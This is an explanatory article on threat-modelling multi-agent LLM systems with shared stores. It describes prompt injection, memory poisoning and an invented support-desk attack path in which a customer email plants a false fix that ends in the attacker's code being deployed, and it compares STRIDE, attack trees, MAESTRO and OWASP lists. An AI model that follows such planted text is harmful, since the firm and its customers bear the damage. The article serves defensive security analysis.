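# Security analysis of multi-agent LLM systems with shared state: attack surfaces, risk ratings and the limits of qualitative risk tiers

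## Agents that share memory, and what a security analysis of them produces

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it one short piece, or token, at a time. An agent is an LLM that uses tools to work step by step on a task someone has given it. The tools are software functions that do things like search the web, open a file or send an email. The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

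A multi-agent system runs several agents on related work. Many such systems let the agents leave information for one another, such as notes in a common memory, entries on a common task list, or files in a common folder. Shared state is any stored information that more than one agent can read or write, and a store is a place that holds it. Shared state saves agents from repeating work. But if one agent copies a sentence from a stranger's email into a store, that sentence can reach another agent that never reads email and has permissions the first one lacks. A security analysis of such a system works out where outside text can enter, where it can stay, and how bad the results could be.

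### Why several agents run together

One reason to divide work among several agents is that a model can read only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent makes a plan and starts several helpers that search in parallel, each with its own context window, instructions and tools. In a 2025 test, Anthropic found that a team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models, both since superseded, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on research questions. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many.

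Later work suggests that much of this kind of gain comes from extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the number of reasoning tokens equal and found that one agent matched or beat a team on questions that require chaining several facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found that teams were on average about four percentage points less accurate than single agents that had repeated tries or a matched budget.

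*PACE* also gives a short proof that if every agent starts from the same material, their messages to one another add no information about the answer beyond what that material contains. Pooling evidence can help only if some agents hold relevant evidence that others lack. A shared store can therefore help most when agents see different material, which matters for security because the store then carries text from each agent's sources to all the others.

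Security is another reason, besides accuracy, to split the work. Separate agents can hold separate tools, so that the agent reading strangers' email is not the one that can change a live website. This follows the principle security engineers call least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task requires. A shared store can undo part of the separation, since text from the email can still reach the agent that can change the website.

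### The forms shared state takes

Long-term memory is the form closest to the everyday meaning of the word. An agent writes a sentence or a paragraph, and software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When an agent later starts on a problem, the system converts the problem into numbers too and fetches the entries that lie closest. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes this as a frequent design for shared memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses what an agent receives as a union of two searches:

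context of agent *i* = R(M*ᵢ*, q*ᵢ*) ∪ R(M*shared*, q*ᵢ*)

Here q*ᵢ* is the agent's query, M*ᵢ* its private memory, M*shared* the common memory, and R the function that fetches matching entries. The formula has no separate term for who wrote an entry. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) make the related point that in conventional systems, similarity alone determines what an agent may retrieve unless the designers add a policy filter. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, a vendor of agent memory, so they have a commercial interest in the filter, but their test supports the concern. On a live memory service built with access limits, an agent could bypass the limits meant to separate agents within one customer's account by requesting an entry by its identifier, until the operator closed the gap.

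A task board lists pieces of work and their status. It derives from the blackboard pattern, in which agents read from and write to a common space and a controller activates each agent when its conditions hold. Anthropic documents a current example, an experimental feature of its coding tool, in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A lead agent creates tasks, which are pending, in progress or completed, and an agent that finishes one can claim the next free task without being assigned it. An agent that picks up a board entry will normally act on it because the entry is a request for work, whereas a memory entry may only be background.

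The same product keeps messages between agents in mailbox files, one per agent, and removes any entry that does not fit the expected format. A harmful request in the right format would pass this check. Agents also share plain files, such as research notes, error logs and drafts, which they find by name or through a pointer in a task. A single file can hold far more text than a typical memory entry.

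Saved run state is the least visible form. The agent framework LangGraph saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, at each step so that a run can resume after a fault or pause for human review, according to *Checkpointers* in LangChain's documentation. IBM Developer distinguishes checkpoints, which keep an agent's place in a workflow, from long-term stores, which hold facts and preferences across many workflows. Text in a checkpoint returns when the run resumes, without a search.

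*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts still more things as persistent state, including permissions, credentials and triggers (stored conditions under which an agent acts unprompted). Research has concentrated on storing and retrieving state. Only 72 of the 435 works address what entitles a stored item to influence an action.

### Why stored text can act as a command

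Most software has a way to keep commands and data apart. SQL injection works when a visitor types a database command into a website's form and the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by marking the visitor's input as data, so that the database engine can never run it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page arrive as one sequence, with no part reserved for commands. If a recruiter's tool asks a model to score a CV, an applicant can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

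Developers surround each part of a model's input with role tags, which label text as coming from the user, a tool, the model's own reasoning and so on, and they train models to treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the tags work. They put identical passages inside five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag.

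The researchers then ran the classifier on a conversation in which every line carried user tags, including lines written in the style of a model's own reasoning. It gave those lines an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text, so style had outweighed the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The models date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones, but the argument from next-token prediction does not depend on when the models were built. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences built into the model. It concludes that the rest of the system must treat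 the model as an untrusted component.

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction although it came from someone without the right to give one. Memory poisoning is planting content in a store so that it misleads whichever agent reads it later. The content can be a command or just a false statement of fact, such as the wrong name for a software package. Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned entry can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended, when the current input looks clean. In one real case, planted text in ChatGPT's memory feature caused the app to send a user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

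Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, stress that the damage an attacker can do depends both on which agents the attacker can reach and on the authority available through them, meaning the credentials, tools and permissions that let an agent act on the world. A trust boundary is a line across which data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. At such boundaries, David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of the party whose text it is processing. Shared state makes this rule hard to apply. An agent reading a note derived from a customer's email needs a record of that origin, which the summarising step that produced the note may well have discarded.

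### The support-desk example

The support-desk example is an invented system, designed so that different methods of analysis can be applied to the same case. In it, five agents handle customers' problems for a small firm that sells an online booking service.

| Agent | What it reads from outside | Its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Customer email | Sends replies to customers |
| Research | Public web pages | Searches and browses the web |
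| Coding | Nothing directly | Edits the code repository |
| Operations | Nothing directly | Holds the deployment credentials, which put code on the live servers |
| Coordinator | Nothing directly | Assigns tasks to the other four |

All five agents read and write four stores. The long-term memory holds past cases and their fixes, and agents search it by similarity. The task board holds open and finished work. The file workspace holds notes, logs and drafts. The saved run state holds a snapshot of each run, from which any agent can continue. The agents exchange messages only through these stores, and no step waits for a person's approval.

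In an ordinary case, a customer emails to report that the calendar shows every booking an hour late. The intake agent saves a summary to memory and opens a task, which the coordinator assigns to the research agent. The research agent finds a public forum discussion of a time-zone fault in a software library and saves notes to the workspace. The coding agent reads the notes and edits the repository. The coordinator then opens a deployment task, and the operations agent runs a tool that copies the repository's current version to the live servers. The email and the forum discussion both led to the operations agent's task, although that agent read neither.

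Outside text crosses one trust boundary at the intake agent and another at the research agent. A third boundary lies inside the system, where the coding and operations agents read stored text that may have come from outsiders. A diagram of only the firm's outer edge would omit this internal boundary.

### What the analysis produces

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what someone could attack, how, and with what result. For the support desk, it produces a list of surfaces, a risk rating for each, and a set of high-consequence scenarios. A surface is a point where an attacker can put content into a system or take information out. Every store is a surface. A scenario follows an attack path, the chain of steps from the attacker's entry point to a harmful result. The table gives one sample row for each of the three outputs.

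| Product | Sample row |
|---|---|
| List of surfaces | Long-term memory: all five agents read and write it; outside text reaches it from customer email and web pages |
| Risk rating | Long-term memory, false entry planted by email: likelihood Medium, impact High, overall tier High |
| High-consequence scenario | An email plants a false "known fix" in memory; the coding agent adds the attacker's package; the operations agent deploys it; the attacker's code runs on the live servers |

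The ratings, like the system, are invented. Likelihood is the chance that an attack of the stated kind happens and succeeds within some period, such as a year. Impact is how much harm a successful attack would do. A tier is a verbal risk level such as Low, Medium or High. Analysts often use the same words to rate likelihood and impact, then combine the two levels into one tier for the overall risk.

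Analysts can have much less evidence for likelihood than for impact. To judge impact, David C suggests assuming the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. For likelihood, recorded incidents of prompt injection remain relatively few, even though OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked it first among the risks of LLM applications in August 2026 for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

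There are four main views on how to judge such risks. The first is that analysts should use their expertise to sort risks into tiers. The second is that they should use a severity score, a number usually from 0 to 10 that a fixed formula computes from rated features of a weakness. The third is that they should estimate probabilities and losses, and compare risks on that basis. The fourth is that they should start with the outcomes the organisation could not accept and trace the attack paths that lead to them.

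## How to list every input and every store

A system's attack surface is the set of all its surfaces. In the early 2000s, Michael Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, devised a way to measure it to compare versions of Windows. He counted opportunities for attack instead of known bugs, because a count of known bugs leaves out the ones nobody has found. His original list had 17 kinds of opportunity, including open network connections, guest accounts and files that anyone can change.

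Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, added three kinds of feature and calculated a total by adding a weight for every instance of each feature. An open network socket adds 1.0. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. By this measure, Windows Server 2003 as installed was much less exposed than earlier versions, which matched anecdotal experience.

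The formal metric that grew out of this work keeps three separate totals:

attack surface = ( Σ d(*m*)/e(*m*), Σ d(*c*)/e(*c*), Σ d(*i*)/e(*i*) )

Here *m* is an entry or exit point, a function through which data enters or leaves the program. *c* is a channel, such as a network connection. *i* is an untrusted data item, which is a file, database record or other piece of persistent data that an entry point reads or an exit point writes. For each element, *d* is the damage an attacker could do with it and *e* is the effort needed to reach it. A function that runs with administrator rights and accepts calls from anyone therefore counts for more than one that has ordinary rights and requires a login.

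Howard and colleagues left the general weighting function open because they thought a precise one would be extremely hard to define, even for a single system. An analyst of an agent system can use the categories without the weights, but should state what counts as a surface. Security professionals understand "attack surface" in different ways, which led Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues to review 644 works that use the phrase. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, ties each surface to an assumption about the attacker's access. This is useful because a stranger cannot directly reach the support desk's task board, but anyone who has taken over one of the desk's agents can.

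### Why stored data matters most

In ordinary software, most stored data is inert. Howard and colleagues called the exceptions executables, meaning data that some interpreter in the system will run. Word processor macros are an example, and switching them off removes the interpreter while the document still opens. In an agent system, the language model is itself an interpreter, and switching it off also stops the agent from reading. A plain note would have little damage potential under Howard and colleagues' metric, but in an agent system it can do as much damage as the authority of the agent reading it allows.

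A shared store also changes the effort side of the ratio, because an attacker who wants to plant text there needs to influence only the most easily reached agent that writes to it. A rough ratio for the store would divide the greatest damage possible through any agent that reads it by the least effort needed to influence any agent that writes to it. For the support desk's long-term memory, the least effort is sending an email, and the agents that read the memory include the one with the deployment credentials.

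Malicious text in a store also keeps affecting agents after the attacker has gone. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares a poisoned memory entry to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker puts hostile code in a website's database and the site delivers it to everyone who opens the page. An injected web page is more like reflected cross-site scripting, where the code reaches a victim only through a particular request, because the page affects an agent only while the agent is handling it.

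Drawing a boundary around each agent puts the long-term memory on the list as an untrusted data item for all five. A single boundary around the whole support desk would leave it off, because no outsider touches the memory directly.

A store that outside content can reach may still be hard to poison. Gadgil and colleagues found that outside content rarely led two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to overwrite their own instruction files. But those agents treat their instruction files as privileged, whereas the intake agent saves what customers write as part of its normal work.

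### From a diagram to a matrix

The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw the data flows: a box for each agent, tool, store and outside party, and an arrow for everything that moves between them.
2. Mark every trust boundary that an arrow crosses.
3. List the external inputs and exits.
4. List the stores, meaning anything that outlasts a single call to the model and can return to an agent's input later.
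5. Fill in a matrix of agents against stores, marking each cell read, write or both, and record for each store how long its entries last, whether their origin survives and whether anyone can revoke them.

OWASP's *Attack Surface Analysis Cheat Sheet* recommends first spending a few hours reading design documents from an attacker's point of view, then going through the source code. It warns that entry points can number in the thousands, so an analyst should group them by type. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) gives a short checklist of an agent's indirect inputs: uploaded documents, files indexed for search, memory entries, tool outputs and tool definitions.

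The third step gives this list for the support desk.

| Surface | Direction | Outside party | Agent concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email and attachments | In | Anyone who knows the support address | Intake |
| Web pages and search results | In | Anyone who can publish a page | Research |
| Third-party software packages | In | The packages' maintainers | Coding adds them, operations deploys them |
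| Replies to customers | Out | Whoever sent the email | Intake |
| Web requests | Out | The owner of the site requested | Research |
| The live booking service | Both | Every visitor | Operations |

Web requests are an exit because an address can carry data. If the research agent requests a page whose address contains a customer's name, the site's owner receives the name.

The matrix derives from the computer scientist Butler Lampson's access control matrix, which Howard and colleagues followed when they modelled access rights as a relation between users or processes, resources and rights. For the support desk as built, the matrix is easy to fill in, but the analyst learns little from it because all 20 cells contain "both". A more informative second version shows only the access each agent needs for its work, assuming that the intake agent looks up past cases as well as saving new ones, the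 coding agent records each fix, and the operations agent saves deployment logs.

| Agent | Long-term memory | Task board | File workspace | Saved run state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Both | Both | None | Own runs only |
| Research | Read | Both | Write | Own runs only |
| Coding | Both | Both | Both | Own runs only |
| Operations | None | Both | Write | Own runs only |
| Coordinator | None | Both | None | Own runs only |

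The two versions can be compared by counting links, where a link means that one agent can write to a store that a different agent can read. As built, each of the four stores has 5 × 4 = 20 links, for a total of 80. With only the access in the table, the memory has 4 links, the task board 20, the workspace 2 and the saved run state none, for a total of 26. Limiting access to what the work requires therefore removes about two thirds of the links. The firm could narrow the task board links by replacing free text in tasks with fixed fields, such as a case number and a status. The number of links does not measure danger, though. The intake agent can still write to memory that the coding agent reads, which is enough for a false "known fix" to reach the code.

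### What to record about each store

Yang and colleagues treat how stored information is arranged as one of eight features that shape an attack on a multi-agent system. They ask where state is kept, who can access it, how long it persists, and whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair what agents derived from it.

Agents, people and ordinary software all write to the stores. In *MemLineage*'s (2026) model of agent memory, the program running the agent saves some entries at the user's request, and the agent saves others because it judged an observation worth keeping. A preference the user stated and a conclusion the agent drew from a web page may look identical in the store, although only the preference has the user's authority.

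For each reader of a store, the analyst should note how entries reach it. Gadgil and colleagues separate files that load automatically at the start of every session from files that an agent opens only if it decides to. Automatic loading is the more dependable route for an attacker. The analyst should also note how the text is labelled. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes each source of an agent's input by its content, role and scope. The role is the level of trust at which the text enters, from the developer's rules at the top down to the output of tools. The scope is whether the text affects one session, one project or everything the user does.

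Li and colleagues found that attackers could use low-trust tool output to get an agent to save their text in a memory file, which then loaded at a higher level of trust in later sessions. An analyst who records only "read" or "write" for each store would miss that increase in trust.

Stored data often lasts longer than anyone intended. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that the session logs of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, stay on disk indefinitely unless someone sets up rotation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by how long they take to appear, including within one model call, within a session and across sessions. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which ended in April 2026, tested attacks that build up across sessions. Gadgil and colleagues have since run such tests on persistent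 files, but analysts should still expect less evidence about long-lived stores.

An entry's origin is the party whose words it carries, which is often not the agent that saved it. Revocation depends on knowing the origin. If a firm learns that an email was malicious, it can delete the email, but it can remove all the entries that agents derived from it only if those entries point back to the email.

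### Surfaces that are easy to miss

The model's input includes a description of each tool that explains when and how to use it. If an outside company provides the tool, the company's text enters the agent's input before the tool runs. Chu cites hidden instructions in the descriptions of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol as a way to extract private data. The protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

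Agents also read configuration files. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a coding agent looks for an AGENTS.md file in the project folder when a session starts and keeps its content in the prompt throughout. The agent can write the first version itself after inspecting the repository, so text already in the repository may shape the agent's standing instructions. Other configuration settings take effect without the model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not stop attacks that use them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two such flaws that Check Point Research found in Claude Code. One let a malicious repository run commands on the user's machine before the program asked whether to trust the repository. The other let a project setting send the agent's traffic, including its login tokens, to an attacker's server.

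Some inputs do not look like documents. Li and colleagues examined the software around 12 widely used agents and found 282 vulnerable sources of input, an average of more than 23 per agent. These included lists of folder names and recent Git messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Their tool searches an agent's source code for such inputs, then runs the agent to confirm that the text arrives. An analyst working only from product documentation would probably have missed many of them. Some vendors, including those of Codex and Gemini CLI, have since released versions that reduce the risk.

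Summaries should have their own line in the inventory because each one is a new entry. When the intake agent summarizes a customer's email, it restates the customer's claim in its own sentence, and deleting the email does not remove that sentence.

Logs become inputs once an agent reads them to troubleshoot. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how strangers without a login could get text into OpenClaw's logs, which the agent read when a user asked for help with a fault. In Eye Security's test, the agent noticed the planted text and warned the user, and the maintainers fixed the flaw before publication. The case still shows that a store can have writers its designers did not count. The support desk may have the same problem if error logs from the live booking service end up in the file workspace. Text that a visitor types into a booking form could then reach the coding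 agent without going through the intake or research agents.

Saved run state can carry program code as well as text. To resume a run, software must turn stored bytes back into working objects. This process, called deserialisation, can run an attacker's code if it is done carelessly. *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, concerns LangGraph, which saves a checkpoint at each step. Anyone able to alter the saved checkpoints might have been able to run code when the program loaded them. The maintainers fixed this in version 4.1.1 of the checkpoint component and noted that an attacker with such access would already have caused a serious incident. To exploit an older flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1527*, the attacker needed only to make the application save a certain kind of content. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* adds that all the storage options shipped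 with LangGraph use the affected component by default, so a developer could be exposed without having chosen it.

Finally, some agents start other agents and pass context to them. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) found that a new agent in OpenClaw could receive its parent's chat history, tool settings and login profiles. If someone later removes planted text from the parent, the child keeps its own copy. The paper proposes a shared log of withdrawn items for the child to check before it relies on anything inherited. Two other frameworks it examined, Hermes and Agent Zero, start agents only for single tasks, so planted text passes on only if it is in the starting instructions. The support desk never starts new agents, but any of its agents can resume any saved run, which has a similar effect. For example, an operations agent that resumes the intake agent's run receives the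 customer's email with the rest of the saved context.

The full record for the support desk has seven rows, but its description includes only four stores. The system is invented, so the entries are assumptions. An analyst of a real system would check each one against the code.

| Store | Who can write | Who can read | How long entries last | Is the origin kept? | Can someone revoke an entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
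| Long-term memory | All five agents | All five, by search | No expiry | Only the name of the agent that saved it | Yes, but notes and code based on it remain |
| Task board | All five agents | All five; the assigned agent acts on it | Finished tasks stay | Only the agent that opened the task | Only until an agent acts on it |
| File workspace | All five agents; perhaps site visitors, through error logs | All five, by file name | Until someone deletes the file | No | Yes, apart from copies |
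| Saved run state | All five agents, automatically; anyone with database access | Whichever agent resumes the run | Until someone deletes it | Partly, as labels in the saved conversation | Only until an agent resumes the run |
| Code repository | Coding agent; package maintainers, indirectly | Coding agent; the deployment tool | Permanently, in the version history | Only the coding agent's name | Yes, by reversing the change and deploying again |
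| Agent instructions and settings | The firm's staff; the coding agent, if the files are in the repository | The agent concerned, at every start | Until someone edits them | Only if the firm keeps a history | Yes, for runs that start later |
| Tool descriptions | The tools' providers | Every agent that has the tool | Until the provider changes them | Yes, the provider | Only by removing the tool |

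The origin column is the weakest because, for most entries, the firm could find out which agent saved the text but not which customer or website supplied it. After an attack, the firm could delete any single entry but could not reliably find all the entries that came from one email.

### Checking the list for gaps

An analyst could check a finished list against published lists of attacks, but researchers have studied some surfaces more than others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 24 papers on attacks through tool responses, 17 on retrieved documents and only 5 on communication between agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system, grouped under user input, tool outputs, messages between agents and manipulation of the coordinating agent. Shared stores have no group of their own, although a store that an agent reads through a tool could fall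 under tool outputs. Threat-modelling methods such as STRIDE and MAESTRO offer further categories.

The September 2026 review by Yang and colleagues suits the purpose better because it separates where an attacker starts from how the attacker's influence moves. It distinguishes four starting positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, such as the forum page that the research agent reads. A user-level adversary acts through an interface meant for users. At the support desk these two have the same reach, since the intake agent accepts email from anyone. They would differ if the firm opened tasks only for paying customers whose identity it had checked.

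A member adversary controls one of the agents, and that agent's row in the matrix shows what the attacker could then write. In the description of the support desk, the coordinator assigns work, but the matrix shows that all five agents can write to the task board, so a hijacked research agent could open a deployment task itself. An infrastructure adversary controls a shared component, such as the database behind the stores. The list therefore includes people whom a diagram of agents would omit, such as the hosting company and any staff with the database password.

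Influence then moves through six interfaces.

| Interface | What happens there | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Outside data or new participants enter | Email, web pages, packages, tool descriptions |
| Message transfer | Information passes between agents | Only through the stores, chiefly the task board |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step or another agent | The four shared stores and the repository |
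| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates or uses a privilege | Deployment tasks, code edits, replies to customers |
| Collective commitment | Separate outputs become one decision | The coordinator's decision to deploy |
| Detection and intervention | Someone monitors, blocks or reverses a step | Nothing |

The last two rows show gaps. Collective commitment applies to the support desk even though it holds no votes, because Yang and colleagues include any point where local outputs trigger a joint action. The coordinator opens a deployment task once the board shows the coding work as finished, and any agent can write that status. A false "finished" status could therefore put an incomplete change on the live servers without anyone tampering with the code.

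The firm has no monitor, so it would probably learn of an attack from its customers. Adding a monitor would help, but it would also lengthen the list of inputs and stores. A monitor built on a language model reads the same outside text as the agents it watches, and Yang and colleagues include defences among the components that an infrastructure adversary may control.

### The paths between surfaces

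Howard and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in adding up surfaces one by one. Their total ignored how services and channels interact, so it gave a network socket opened by a service with administrator rights the same weight as one opened by an ordinary service. A list of an agent system's surfaces has the same weakness. In the support desk's list, customer email leads to an agent that can only send replies, while the agent with the deployment credentials reads nothing directly from outside. Each row looks tolerable alone, but the danger is that an attack could pass from the first agent to the second.

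Yang and colleagues give an example from published attacks in which outside content passes through honest agents to one with a privileged tool. Each agent receives a plausible request from another agent and handles it properly, so someone can detect the violation only by tracing the content from start to finish. For the same reason, protecting one surface may achieve little. If the firm filtered every entry in long-term memory, the text of a malicious email could still reach the coding agent through a task on the board.

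An analyst can use the matrix to find such routes. A writer and a reader in the same column make one possible step, and the analyst can chain these steps by working backwards from the worst outcomes. Even a complete chain shows only what the permissions allow. The intake agent's summary might drop the attacker's instruction, or the coding agent might read it and ignore it. Only tests on working systems can establish how often either happens.

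## What established threat-modelling methods find and miss

Once an analyst has listed a system's stores and routes, threat-modelling methods help identify what an attacker might do at each one. They supply categories, diagrams or known attacks to work through. The support desk's long-term memory is a good place to compare the methods, since every agent uses it and outside text can reach it.

### STRIDE

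STRIDE is a Microsoft method named after the initials of its six threat categories. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) describes four steps: the analyst draws a data-flow diagram, matches its elements to the categories, uses checklists to find concrete threats in each category, and writes them up. Threats in all six categories can involve the memory.

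| Category | Meaning | Example at the long-term memory |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program passes as another | An entry claims to record a decision by the firm's staff |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without the right to | An outsider plants a false "known fix" |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action | The entry names the intake agent, so nobody can show which customer supplied the text |
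| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | The intake agent finds a similar past case and quotes one customer's details to another |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users lose access to something | Thousands of near-identical emails crowd useful cases out of the search results |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access to protected resources | A stranger's email influences what goes onto the live servers |

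Engineers first applied the categories to a product as a whole. In the later per-element version, the analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time and uses a standard table to see which categories apply. All six apply to a process, such as an agent. Spoofing and repudiation apply to an outside party, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data store.

An analyst who followed that table would find the false "known fix" in the memory, but not the elevation of privilege that makes it dangerous. The table suits ordinary software, where stored data is mostly inert. In an agent system, the analyst also has to check for elevation of privilege at every agent that reads the memory.

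*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) tested the per-element version against the per-interaction version, in which the analyst considers pairs of components that exchange data. The per-interaction version suits shared memory better because the analyst considers the planted text in memory together with the coding agent's authority, which the text could misuse, although each pair covers only one step of an attack path.

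Tampering, too, covers this attack only if the category is interpreted broadly. Scandariato and colleagues define it as illegitimate modification, but the customer is allowed to send email and the intake agent is allowed to save notes, so the false fix can enter the memory without anyone breaking an access rule.

### Attack trees

An attack tree shows how the steps of an attack fit together. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into what the attacker needs to achieve it. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while an AND node requires all of them. This is a tree for the worst outcome of a false "known fix".

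- The attacker's code runs on the live servers (AND)
  - A false fix naming the attacker's package is in long-term memory (OR)
    - The intake agent saves it from an email
    - The research agent saves it from a web page
    - Someone with the database password writes it
  - The coding agent retrieves the entry while working on a case
  - The coding agent adds the package to the repository
  - The operations agent deploys the repository

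To count the distinct attacks, the analyst adds the options at an OR node and multiplies them at an AND node. This tree has 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3 attacks. If another agent could also copy the fix into a task for the coding agent, the second branch would have two options and the total would be 6.

The tree also helps in choosing defences. Filtering customer email would remove only one of the three ways to plant the fix. Requiring a person to approve every new package would block all three attacks, because they all need the step it blocks, which sits directly under the AND node.

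An attack tree only covers a goal that someone has already thought of. A false entry could also lead the intake agent to send customers to a fake payment page, and that attack needs a separate tree. The basic notation also doesn't show delay, so an entry that sits unnoticed for six months looks the same as one that takes effect at once. STRIDE's reference book supplies 12 ready-made trees of typical threats, but they predate language-model agents.

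### PASTA and LINDDUN

PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis) starts from the organisation's objectives. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) lists its seven stages: objectives, technical scope, application breakdown, threats, weaknesses, attack modelling, and risk and impact. If the firm's main objective is a reliable booking service, an analyst would probably reach the memory quickly, since it influences the code that goes live. PASTA also requires the analyst to consider who would want to attack and why. It gives little guidance on how text in a memory misleads a model, and it takes more time and staff than simpler methods.

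LINDDUN covers privacy under seven categories: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. These help analysts find problems with the memory that need no attacker. Customers may not know that the firm keeps their complaints indefinitely. Separate entries may together identify someone whom no single entry names. The firm would also struggle to honour requests to delete personal data, because notes derived from that data remain. LINDDUN would miss the false fix, which need not contain any personal data.

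The security list, STRIDE, and the privacy list, LINDDUN, can also conflict. A user's ability to deny an action is a threat under STRIDE, while being unable to deny it can be a threat under LINDDUN. Keeping the customer's name with every memory entry would help the firm trace an attack, but it would also leave more personal data in the store.

### MAESTRO, and a defence of STRIDE

Huang argues that these older methods do not adequately cover some threats from agents: unpredictable decisions, goals that drift from what the designers intended, attacks on machine-learning models, and collusion between agents. His alternative, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. Applying the layers to the long-term memory leads to threats such as these.

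| Layer | Example at the long-term memory |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model follows text in an entry as an instruction |
| 2. Data operations | Someone plants entries, steals them or blocks access to them |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The memory software contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker moves from another machine to the one holding the database |
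| 5. Evaluation and observability | Someone falsifies the records that the firm would use to investigate |
| 6. Security and compliance | False entries mislead a security agent, if the firm adds one |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | An entry falsely claims to come from the operations agent |

This is a wider search than most analysts would make with STRIDE alone, especially for the software and machines around the memory, but analysts still have to interpret the categories. Huang includes vector stores and retrieval in layer 2, but defines data poisoning there as manipulating training data. The support desk's memory changes what a model reads while it is working, without training it.

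Most of these threats arguably fit STRIDE's categories, provided the diagram shows each store as an element. Planting an entry in a store is tampering, impersonating an agent is spoofing, and a stranger directing an agent's tools through text is elevation of privilege. Some of MAESTRO's entries, including repudiation and denial of service, have the same names as STRIDE's categories.

This reply is largely right about deliberate attacks on the memory, provided the analyst looks for elevation of privilege at the agents that read the store and counts permitted writes as tampering. It works less well where there is no attacker. If the research agent misreads a forum thread and saves a wrong fix, nobody has tampered with anything, but the coding agent may act on the error as it would on a planted one. STRIDE's categories mostly describe someone abusing a system, so an analyst using them could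 easily miss accidental errors that spread. Huang's concerns about drifting goals and collusion raise the same difficulty.

### OWASP's agentic lists

OWASP publishes lists of threats specific to agents. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies its general agent threats to systems with several agents. A ranked list followed in December 2025, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce with real incidents. Three of its entries bear directly on shared memory:

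- memory and context poisoning
- insecure inter-agent communication, where forged messages misdirect other agents
- cascading failures, where a false signal passes through automated steps and does more damage as it goes

The list has an advantage over STRIDE because it already includes poisoned memory, so analysts don't have to come up with the idea themselves. But one false "known fix" at the support desk belongs under all three headings. It is poisoned memory, it is also a misleading message because the agents communicate only through stores, and it can cascade if the coding agent keeps applying it and saving new notes.

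The heading under which an analyst files a threat affects which defence they choose. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) reports that OWASP's controls for memory poisoning include checking every write, recording its source and being able to roll it back, while its controls for communication include digital signatures. A signature would correctly show that the intake agent wrote the entry, but would do nothing about the customer's false claim inside it.

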